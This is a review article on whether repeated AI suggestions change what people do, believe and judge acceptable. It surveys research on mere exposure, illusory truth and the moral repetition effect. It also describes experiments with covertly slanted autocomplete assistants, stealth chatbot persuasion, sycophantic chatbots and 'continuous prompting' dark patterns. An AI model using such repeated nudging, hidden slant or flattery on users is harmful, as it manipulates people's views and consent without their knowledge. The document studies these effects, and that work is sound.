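# Whether Repeated AI Suggestions Change What People Do and Think

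## What the question asks and what would answer it

AI assistants repeatedly make suggestions to the same people. They finish sentences, recommend purchases, give advice and ask for access to files, accounts and contact lists, and the user can decline each time. Psychologists have studied repetition since at least the 1960s and have found that it can make a thing familiar, better liked or tiresome. It is harder to determine whether repetition can also make an action acceptable to someone who first turned it down, and few researchers have studied this in people who use the same AI system every day.

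Suppose a phone assistant offers to search its user's contacts for friends who use the same service. The user refuses, because nobody has asked those friends whether they mind. The assistant repeats the offer every week, and in the sixth week the user accepts. Contact importing is an ordinary feature, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers as an option that users can switch off in their device settings. The weekly repetition is invented for this example, but regulators know the pattern. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, calls it "continuous prompting". Timelex's *The EDPB sheds light on 'dark patterns' in the new Guidelines 3/2022* gives one of the board's examples, a pop-up that keeps urging users to give access to their contacts.

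### What a yes can mean

The assistant's log would show five refusals and a consent, but not the reason for the change. The user may simply have wanted the pop-up gone. This is compliance, which means doing what a system suggests, whatever one thinks of it. Or the user may have come to see contact matching as useful. This is attitude change, a measured shift in how a person evaluates an action, policy or claim. Or the user may still see little use in the feature but no longer feel that it wrongs anyone. This is a change in acceptability, which means how permissible a person judges an action to be. Acceptability could have changed even if the user had never consented, since people think many things permissible that they never do.

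Long before chatbots, an experiment showed that the conditions that produce the most compliance may not produce the most attitude change. Kelman (2006) describes the experiment, which he published in 1953, in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that went against their own views, and then wrote essays. Kelman pushed one group hard to support the message, with firm instructions and an assured reward, and gave another group much more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their attitudes most on questionnaires, including those whose essays had not conformed. Kelman later used "compliance" more narrowly than this report does, to mean influence that people accept to win a reward or approval or to avoid a penalty. He argued that such behaviour appears only while the person applying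 the pressure can observe it. A phone permission, however, stays on after a single tap until the user finds the setting and changes it, so a company that wants only the phone numbers does not need to change anyone's mind.

AI persuasion shows a similar split between opinion and action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a chat on a neutral topic. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other, and neither figure differs reliably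 from zero. With so few versions, and with signing effects that ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points in the second experiment, the study could easily have missed a real link. Perhaps more telling is an exploratory result that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. By analogy, some of the users who eventually share their contacts may never have objected in principle and may just not have got round to it.

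Acceptability needs its own measure. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then argued for leniency wherever the first rating was above the midpoint. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for those misdeeds fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 on their return. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, so a person can judge an act less wrong and still want the same penalty. Selecting high ratings can itself produce a drop, because extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report checks that exclude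 this explanation, but the sample is small. Each misdeed came up in only one conversation, so the study shows how to measure acceptability but does not test repetition.

### Four kinds of repetition

The contacts case combines several kinds of repetition. The simplest is seeing the same message again, with no request to accept or refuse. *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment of this kind by Pillai, Fazio and Effron. Over 15 days they texted 607 people headlines about fictional corporate misconduct, sending each headline between two and 15 times, and on day 16 they asked how unethical the behaviour was.

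A request repeated after a refusal differs from the original request, even if the wording is identical. It implies that the refusal did not settle the matter, and the user has to spend time and attention giving the same answer again. It can also provoke reactance, the resistance people put up when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose.

An assistant can also make many different suggestions that lean the same way. It might never repeat its question about contacts, but recommend a group chat one week, mention a friend-finding feature the next, and later remark that typing in numbers by hand is tedious. No single message would look like pressure. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that persuasion spread over sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one conversation, which is the focus of most safety testing.

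Finally, using one system for a long time is a form of repetition even if no suggestion ever recurs, because the user keeps returning to the same system. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through daily surveys, found that how close they felt to an AI and how competent they thought it was depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation. A user therefore sees the source of a suggestion differently in week six than in week one.

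By the time the imaginary user taps yes, he or she has read the same words six times, refused five times and spent over a month with the assistant. Any of these could have led to the yes. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to another, because a headline experiment involves no refusals and a study of companionship may involve no proposal.

### The shape of the effect

The dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, describes how the effect changes as exposures add up. The effect could grow steadily, so that the twentieth exposure would add as much as the second, or it could level off, so that most of the effect would come from the early exposures. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) describe the classic finding on liking in similar terms, saying that liking increases with repetition "at least up to some limit". The effect could also rise and then fall, as when a welcome reminder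 becomes a nuisance, or further exposures could make no difference. In an experiment reported in The Psychologist, people saw some faces more often than others and rated how much they would like each person. The data gave substantial evidence against an effect of repetition.

"Dose" can mean the strength of an exposure or the number of exposures, and the two need separate treatment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a would-be friend. When they compared these strengths, participants found moderately friendly versions more appealing than cold or very effusive ones. In a separate result, the friendly versions became less appealing over successive sessions.

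These shapes affect what an experiment can find. If acceptability rises until the fifth exposure and returns to its starting level by the tenth, a study that compares one exposure with ten will find no effect, but comparing one with five will show a clear increase. Experimenters need to test several numbers of exposures to distinguish a rise and fall from no change.

Repeated requests can also increase compliance by chance alone. If a user has the same chance *p* of saying yes to each request, regardless of what went before, the chance of at least one yes in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per request, that is about 26% after six requests and 64% after twenty. The curve rises and levels off as a persuasion effect might, even though the user has not become more willing. A growing total of granted permissions is therefore poor evidence that repetition changes minds.

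### The "moral habituation" hypothesis

Habituation, in psychology, is a weakening response to a stimulus as it recurs. *Algorithmic Habituation* (Mladin, Rad and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to people who use AI. It proposes that users come to expect the regular patterns in a system's outputs, then spend less effort on each output and question them less, and eventually settle into a routine. The review applies this account to thinking, decisions, creative work and morals. It uses "moral habituation" to mean a "progressive desensitization to ethical concerns associated with AI outputs". On this view, the user in the contacts case would feel a pang at the first request and hardly any at the sixth.

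The review also gives a formula, in which habituation at the next moment equals habituation now plus a learning rate times a function of how intensely the person uses the system, how settled their expectations are, and how regular the outputs are. Unless that function can be negative, habituation can never decrease, and the formula could not describe a user who grows more irritated with each prompt or recovery after a break, which is a standard feature of habituation in animals and people. Mladin and colleagues offer the formula only as a heuristic. They present no new data and state that the framework "has not yet been empirically validated", so moral habituation to AI is so far a theoretical claim.

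It is also unclear which response is supposed to weaken. If users' unease fades, they will probably accept more suggestions. If their attention fades, they will probably dismiss the prompt without reading it and accept no more than before, perhaps fewer. Both patterns occur in hospitals. Clinicians may rely too much on a computer's recommendations, which researchers call automation bias, or stop heeding its warnings, which is called alert fatigue. "Habituation" could describe either pattern, so a finding that people react less to repeated suggestions would not by itself support the moral claim. Their ratings of the action would also have to change.

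### A test that could settle it

To test the claim, an experimenter needs groups that differ in how often they receive a suggestion and in as little else as possible. In random assignment, a computer decides by chance which group each person joins. This tends to spread trusting, busy or stubborn people evenly across the groups. The control group does not receive whatever is being tested, so it shows what would have happened without it.

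An eight-week trial with 3,160 people shows how to read the results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, the groups differed by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. An SD effect is the difference between groups divided by the spread of people's answers, so readers can compare studies that use different scales. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from roughly zero to 0.069. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 studies. Zero is at the very edge of this interval, and a large effect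 is far outside it.

In the same trial, a single open argument with a chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 SD. The open argument was a whole conversation about the policy, while the quiet version mentioned the policy in passing during conversations about other topics. Because the content differed along with the number of exposures, the comparison doesn't show that one exposure works better than many. To hold content constant, a study would have to give the same suggestion once to some people and ten times to others.

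Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, state the required comparison exactly. They write about doctors and others who make a series of decisions with a computer's recommendation in view. Their "habituation effect" at a given step is the average outcome if people have had the recommendation at every step so far, minus the average outcome if the same people had it for the first time at that step. Their "immediate effect" compares a first recommendation with none. The two add up to the full effect of always having the recommendation as against never having it:

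full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

An ordinary trial, in which one group always has the tool and another never does, measures only the overall effect. It may not distinguish a strong initial effect that fades from a weak one that grows. To separate the initial effect from later changes, Wang and Baiocchi propose adding people who start using the tool at randomly chosen times and others who stop at randomly chosen times. Those who stop show what effect remains after the suggestions end. Of the 274 randomised trials of such tools that they reviewed, 51 dealt in any way with behaviour that changes under repeated exposure. Their method assumes that the software stays fixed throughout the trial, which is not true of a system that learns from each refusal.

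When a request is repeated every week, people who agree early stop receiving it. Those still receiving it in week six are the most determined refusers, so the rate of agreement per request can fall even if nobody has changed. A cleaner design would randomise people after their first refusal to get the request either every week or only once more, in week six. The experimenter would then ask everyone, including those who still refuse, how useful and how permissible the action seems. Asking both straight away and some weeks later would distinguish a lasting change from one that disappears within days.

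Longer AI studies have so far only partly answered the question. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations and found their convictions largely stable. They randomly assigned people to AI models, but everyone had all four conversations, so there is no single-conversation group for comparison. Kirk and colleagues studied both people who had one session and people who had four weeks of sessions, all from the same pool of volunteers, but ran these as separate trials and did not randomise anyone between one session and many.

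Even a trial that met every condition would have weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users, and that long studies lose participants. When suggestions are repeated, dropout is unlikely to be random, because the people they annoy most have the most reason to quit. If the analysis leaves those people out, the suggestions will look more welcome than they were.

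## Experiments without AI: how repetition changes liking, belief and moral judgement

The oldest evidence on repetition comes from experiments on its simplest form, repeated exposure without any request. These experiments can show whether familiarity by itself changes what people like, believe and condemn, and by how much, but they can't show how users respond to repeated requests.

### Liking

The mere exposure effect is that people tend to like things better simply because they have encountered them before. Zajonc set out the standard test in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He showed people invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of men, some once or twice and others as many as 25 times. People guessed that the words and characters they had seen most often had more pleasant meanings, and they expected to like the men in the most familiar photographs better.

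In *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) pooled 268 estimates from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise with exposure and then decline. Psychologists often explain the rise by processing fluency, the ease with which people take in something they have met before. On this account, the ease is mildly pleasant, and people think the pleasure comes from the thing itself.

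Repetition also increases liking for material that people dislike, though it does not make them fond of it. Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, showed 296 Americans false political headlines. On a 100-point scale, participants rated their liking at 28.5 for headlines they had already seen four times and 25.2 for new ones. Similarly, a phone user might like a weekly prompt slightly more because it is familiar but still not want what it offers.

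### Belief

Repetition also makes claims seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the statements that appeared every time, whether true or false, but not in the others.

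Seeing a statement once, briefly, can be enough to make it seem truer. Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, showed 60 Americans 20 flattering stereotypes, such as "Italians are family-oriented", for two seconds each. The participants then rated those 20 and 20 others from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true). The repeated stereotypes averaged 4.14 and the others 3.93. Most participants had presumably heard these stereotypes many times already, so two more seconds made a difference even after years of exposure.

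The usual explanation is again fluency, which people take as a sign of truth. They rely on it less when they have a better basis for judgement. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Brashier and colleagues had some people rate statements for interest and others rate them for truthfulness. When everyone later judged accuracy, repetition raised belief only among those who had first rated interest. In another experiment, Effron and Raj told participants just before the final ratings that every headline was false, and the repeated headlines then seemed no more accurate than the new ones.

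Familiarity can even count against a claim. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that people were also more likely to think that repeated statements circulate as fake news on social media, regardless of whether the statements were true. People seem to notice that they have seen a statement before and then interpret that familiarity according to the question they are answering.

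### Agreement with an argument

An argument takes more thought to follow than a headline or a face, and people can think of objections to it. In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students a recorded argument one, three or five times. The students then rated their agreement and listed the thoughts they had had while listening. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one or five. Students listed the fewest objections after three hearings, while thoughts unrelated to the topic increased with each repetition.

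Cacioppo and Petty proposed that two processes produce this curve. The first few hearings give people more opportunity to take in the message's reasons, which helps the message if those reasons are good. After that there is nothing new to take in, and boredom or a sense of pressure makes people look for faults.

How many times a message can be repeated before it starts to backfire depends on the material. In *Advertising Repetition*, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) pooled experiments on repeated advertisements and found that attitudes were most favourable at around ten exposures. About half that number was already too many for Cacioppo and Petty's students. Recall of the advertisements was still increasing at the eighth exposure. People may tolerate more repetitions of an advertisement because it takes less time and effort than a recorded argument. The limit for an assistant's one-line prompt could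 be different from both.

### The moral repetition effect

Someone can believe that a feature works as described and feel comfortable with it, yet still think it wrong to use. The closest evidence on whether repetition makes things seem more acceptable comes from research on the moral repetition effect, in which people judge a misdeed less harshly after repeatedly reading about it.

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments, six of them preregistered, with 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities. Participants judged misdeeds less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same descriptions. The misdeeds included sharing fake news, business wrongdoing and everyday bad behaviour. By contrast, views on punishment did not clearly change in the chatbot study by Teng and colleagues.

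In laboratory studies like these, people read the repeated descriptions minutes apart and rate them minutes later. Any dulling of their reactions might wear off overnight, or might never develop if they did other things between readings. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) addresses this problem with the texting experiment described in the first section, which ran on people's own phones.

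They recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For 15 days, each participant received five headlines a day by text message, one every two hours from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. Eight false headlines about corporate wrongdoing recurred on different schedules. In one, a flight attendant slapped a baby for crying, and in another, headphones exploded in a man's ear. True headlines filled the remaining slots so that everyone got the same number of texts. Participants replied to each text by rating how interesting the headline was, and earned five cents per reply.

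On day 16, participants (n = 607) rated how unethical the behaviour described in each of 16 headlines was. They had already received eight of the headlines, and the other eight were new to them. The researchers rotated the headlines through the schedules, so a headline that was new to one participant was one that another had received every day for two weeks. Because each person rated both received and new headlines, dropout could not leave different people in the two conditions. Dropout could still affect whom the results describe, because only people who had answered at least half of the texts could take the final survey.

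The average rating was 79.40 out of 100 for repeated headlines and 80.85 for new ones. The difference estimated by the statistical model was 1.43 points, with a standard error of 0.57. This was roughly half the difference of about 3 points found in the two most similar laboratory experiments, which were not run on people's phones as this one was. Participants are unlikely to have rated repeated headlines differently because they guessed the study's purpose. When Pillai and colleagues asked the 607 participants what the study was about, only three mentioned a link between repetition and moral judgement, and 14 more mentioned desensitisation or changing feelings.

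### The curve from one view to sixteen

The headlines came up two, four, eight or 16 times, and the count includes the final survey. A headline with two views had thus arrived by text only once, and a new headline has one view. This range allowed Pillai and colleagues to estimate a dose-response curve. Where ln is the natural logarithm, the fitted equation is:

predicted rating = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(number of views)

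The rating falls with the logarithm of the number of views, so each doubling of views lowers it by 0.80 × ln 2, or about 0.55 points. The drop from one view to two is the same as the drop from eight to 16. Going from one view to 16 takes four doublings, which lowers the rating by about 2.2 points.

| Views | Predicted rating | Average drop for each view added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.82 | |
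| 2 | 80.27 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 79.71 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 79.16 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 78.60 | 0.07 |

The second view thus lowers the rating as much as the last eight together. This may explain why Effron earlier found more lenient judgements at the second reading than at the first, but no clear further change by the sixth. On the fitted curve, going from two views to six would lower the rating by only 0.9 points, which is easy to miss. The logarithmic curve also fitted the phone data better than a straight line or a single drop after the first exposure.

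If the same curve continued, a headline that someone read every day for ten years would lose about 6.6 points and still rate above 74. No experiment has tested anything like this, and the curve could flatten or turn well before then. Even within the 16 days, part of the slope might reflect how recently people had seen each headline. They last received the 16-view headlines the day before the survey, but last received some of the four-view headlines four days before it.

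### Why condemnation softens

The leading explanation is that people get less angry each time, which is called affective desensitisation. Participants in the phone study also rated how angry each headline made them, how unusual the behaviour was and how true the report seemed. Pillai and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the change in moral ratings each of these explained. Reduced anger accounted for a drop of 0.97 points. The behaviour also seemed less unusual, perhaps because people mistake what is familiar for what is common, and this accounted for another 0.25 points.

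Perceived truth played a smaller part. People rated repeated headlines as truer than new ones, at 51.1 out of 100 against 47.3. The estimated effect of repetition through perceived truth was 0.08 points towards leniency, although one might expect people to condemn a misdeed more if they think it really happened. Pillai and colleagues speculate that people who want to believe the world is just have more reason to explain away real wrongs than fictional ones. The direct link between perceived truth and moral ratings was not statistically significant, so this explanation remains a guess.

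Mediation analysis can't rule out that participants reported less anger because they judged an act less wrong, since they gave both ratings in the same survey. Changing the basis on which people judge is a stronger test. Effron told some participants to rely on reason instead of emotion, and the repetition effect disappeared. In a study of 761 people, Effron and Raj asked some to follow their first instinct and others to deliberate and type two reasons before each rating. Repetition lowered condemnation by 2.8 points in the instinct group and 1.4 in the deliberating group. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when they excluded headlines that participants had mistaken for true. Deliberation may therefore reduce the effect of repetition, but the evidence is mixed.

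Repetition can also make a misdeed seem worse, if people take it as a sign that everyone is talking about the misdeed. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people, in which each report of a corporate wrong came from a different source. Hearing about a wrong from several sources dulled people's emotions but also made the wrong seem more infamous, and people usually still condemned it less. When the researchers added that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, people's emotions were still dulled, but their condemnation no longer fell.

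The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* compares these results with earlier experiments whose headlines did not indicate how widely the story had spread. The repetition effect was smaller when several sources had carried the story, as the theory predicts, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. In one of the new experiments, where different social-media users appeared to share the same headline, the drop was 3.09 points, almost the same as the average of 3.11 in the earlier experiments.

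When an assistant repeats a suggestion privately to one person, the user gets no sign from the repetition that other people disapprove. If Brady and Effron are right, the process that hardens moral judgement would then be absent, leaving only the one that softens it. This is an inference from their model, which they tested on news.

### Milder wrongs and the participant's own conduct

An assistant would not normally suggest anything like slapping a baby, but a second experiment by Mattavelli and colleagues tested a more ordinary act, applying a stereotype to someone. They first told 90 participants why even flattering stereotypes do harm, then asked them to rate how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group. The average rating was 42.1 out of 100 for stereotypes they had seen once earlier, against 44.2 for those they had not just seen. So the effect can appear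 for acts that people consider only moderately wrong, although the statistical evidence here was modest.

Effect sizes in this literature are calculated in different ways, so they need careful reading. Mattavelli and colleagues report an effect of 0.27, which is the average change of 2.1 points divided by how much that change varied from person to person. Dividing the same 2.1 points by the spread of the ratings themselves, as for an SD effect, gives about 0.13. The 0.12 that Pillai and colleagues report was also calculated the first way, so comparing it with the 0.034 SD from the eight-week political trial doesn't show that headlines work three or four times as well as a chatbot.

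Sharing false news is the closest of these acts to something participants might do themselves, because anyone with a phone can do it. Effron and Raj took 12 false headlines about American politics from a fact-checking website and showed each participant six of them. In the first experiment, 138 people saw their six headlines four times each, then learned that all 12 were false. They judged it less unethical to publish the headlines they had already seen than the new ones. They also said they would be slightly more likely to "like" and share the familiar headlines if an acquaintance posted them, and slightly less likely to block that person. In a further experiment with 796 people, seeing a headline just once beforehand also softened moral judgement, though by less.

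In a later experiment, the 296 people whose liking ratings appear above were this time not told that the headlines were false until the end. Repetition led them to rate sharing a headline as 4.6 points less unethical, or 2.0 points less after the researchers adjusted for how accurate, likeable and popular the headlines seemed. To measure behaviour, the researchers then had participants pick four of the 12 headlines to pass on to people in a future study. On average, they picked 2.25 headlines they had seen before and 1.75 new ones, compared with the two of each expected by chance.

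Repetition affected which headlines people passed on, but everyone had to pick four, so this result is limited evidence about compliance. Most of the same participants were unwilling to share either familiar or new headlines on social media. When they rated how likely they would be to share them, the averages were 1.85 for familiar headlines and 1.65 for new ones, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all likely".

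Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) independently replicated the basic finding on moral judgement in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*. They used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and again found less condemnation after repetition. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They also tested whether asking people to assess accuracy would change the effect, but the evidence was insufficient to tell.

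The experiments all used 100-point scales, so their results can stand side by side.

| Experiment | What people judged | Earlier exposures | New | Repeated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron and Raj, 138 people | Publishing a headline labelled false | 4 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 4.1 |
| Effron and Raj, 796 people | Publishing a headline labelled false | 1 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 1.4 |
| Effron and Raj, 296 people | Sharing an unlabelled false headline | 4 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 4.6 |
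| Pillai and colleagues, 607 people | Corporate wrongdoing, by text message | 1 to 15 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 1.4 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues, 90 people | Applying a flattering stereotype | 1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 2.1 |

The drops range from about one to five points, whether people considered the act moderately or severely wrong to begin with. The two largest drops come from experiments in which people saw the headline four times within a few minutes of rating it.

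### From headlines to suggestions

Suppose the user's sense of the wrong done to friends, in the contacts example from the first section, followed the curve from the phone study. It would fall by 0.80 × ln 6, or about 1.4 points out of 100, between the first prompt and the sixth. That could change the answer of someone who was already close to saying yes, but is unlikely to change the answer of someone with a firm objection. In the study by Teng and colleagues, a single conversation in which a chatbot argued for leniency lowered ratings by the equivalent of about 6 points on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the people and the misdeeds differed, but it suggests that familiarity alone has only a weak effect on moral judgement.

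A suggestion also differs from a headline in ways that make even a 1.4-point effect uncertain. The headline effect works mainly through fading anger, but a request for contacts may never have made the user angry. Participants in the headline studies judged what a company or publisher had done and had nothing to gain from leniency. A user who accepts a suggestion gets what it offers and so has a motive to find it acceptable, but accepting also makes the user responsible for it, which is a reason to be careful. It is unclear which would have more influence. Unlike a headline, a repeated prompt also asks for something, and the request can provoke reactance or make people want to stay consistent with their earlier refusal.

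Another difference is that Pillai and colleagues paid people to respond to every text, whereas a phone user can swipe a prompt away without reading it. People's responses to health prompts also often fade over time. An assistant can vary its wording, but the effect of repetition may not depend on identical wording. In another experiment from the supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, 1,003 people saw several news outlets' headlines about the same misdeed. They still rated misdeeds they had already read about as 1.9 points less unethical than new ones. An assistant that mentions friend-finding in a different way each week could in principle have the same effect as one that repeats itself word for word.

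The effect of repetition may also depend on how a suggestion is phrased. Mattavelli and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which repetition raised belief much less when the information appeared as a question. Assistants often phrase their proposals as questions, such as whether the user would like to find friends. They usually give their reasons as statements, for instance that matching contacts is safe or that most people turn it on, so repetition may strengthen the reasons more than the proposal itself.

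## Single-session experiments: many AI suggestions within one task

A writing assistant can offer a new suggestion whenever the writer pauses, and although the wording seldom repeats, the suggestions can all lean the same way. A person writing a short post may pass over several slanted suggestions within minutes. Most experiments on repeated AI suggestions similarly present them in a single session. These experiments leave little doubt that a run of suggestions can change what people write, think and decide. It is harder to tell whether repetition is the cause, because the suggestions also contain arguments and participants are getting used to the task.

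### Biased autocomplete

This line of research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. When a writer stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which appeared letter by letter in grey. The writer could accept it word by word or ignore it. In early tests the model had drifted towards the opinions of writers who argued strongly, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

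The suggestions had a large effect on the posts. Unaided writers argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Opinions changed less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effects of the two assistants on opinion were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

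Convenience explains part of the change in the posts. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's slant most closely. But those who spent four to six minutes also wrote differently from the control group, and participants overall wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because stating a view can commit people to it. The assistants had shifted even these recollections, by 0.14 SD. People whose memory of their old opinion shifts toward their new one will find it hard to notice that they have changed their minds.

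Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in Science Advances in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group had an AI assistant whose suggestions, about 24 words each, favoured the tests. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided, and a control group had no help. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide its purpose.

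On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. This would be about a third of a standard deviation if answers varied as much as those on basic income in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues. The assistant also changed opinions more than the fixed list did.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants gave their views weeks before the writing task, a baseline that Jakesch and colleagues had not collected. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not.

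### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people who used the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. The comparison is not randomised, because these people chose to accept nothing, but that choice probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none had probably started out further from its view.

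Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not determine why opinions moved, and listed three possible explanations. People may adjust an attitude to match what they have just written, they may infer what they think from what they wrote, or the suggestions may make arguments for one side come to mind more easily. Only the third could explain a shift in someone who read the suggestions and wrote nothing like them. But the results from people who accepted no suggested words do not rule out the first two, because those people could still have put the assistant's points in their own words.

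AI text can also affect people who only read it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results with or without an AI-generated summary. Those who saw one reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle.

### Warnings and debriefing

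Most people who used the slanted assistants did not notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted the writer's own view, only 30% of participants in the 2023 experiment thought its suggestions were unbalanced. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected a warning to help because most people had not noticed the bias.

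By contrast, in Effron and Raj's headline experiments, telling people that every headline was false removed the effect of repetition on belief. Those people knew whether each claim was true, whereas people who learn that an assistant is biased still don't know whether its arguments for standardised testing are sound or how far to correct their opinions.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar failure with sycophantic AI, which sides with its users or flatters them. People discussed a personal problem over eight messages with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. This experiment is more relevant than autocomplete to whether AI changes what people find acceptable, because the chatbot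 kept telling users they had done nothing wrong.

People's suspicion of an AI can weaken its influence when it is openly trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to persuade people of economists' consensus view on a topic they had misunderstood. It persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's arguments in a debate than a phrase suggested in the middle of their own sentence.

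### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Questions about the death penalty have no correct answer, so the autocomplete experiments cannot show whether an assistant made anyone's judgement worse. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with correct answers. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, following a simple rule about which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a simulated AI's recommendation above each image. The recommendation was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right for the rest.

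In the first experiment, with 169 students, the AI gave these misleading recommendations on ten of the 60 images. Students with the AI made an average of 2.21 errors on those ten images, compared with 0.69 for students without it.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added a phase in which everyone worked without the AI. People who had used the AI earlier still misjudged 18% of the samples it had always got wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. The AI also affected their judgments of new samples. Given five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they put an average of 2.91 in the category that matched the AI's error, compared with 2.15 for people who had never used it.

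The third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of them. These participants first judged 40 images alone and got nearly all of them right, but once they had the AI's help, they made as many errors on the misleading samples as people who had started with it. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not prevent these errors either, since about 81% of participants in this experiment said they had detected some.

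Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have continued because people needed time to start looking carefully again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. The results for the evenly mixed images fit the second explanation better, because careless looking would not by itself push answers towards the AI's error. The experiments show only that the errors last for minutes, since people worked alone directly after using the AI, although the paper describes the influence as long-term.

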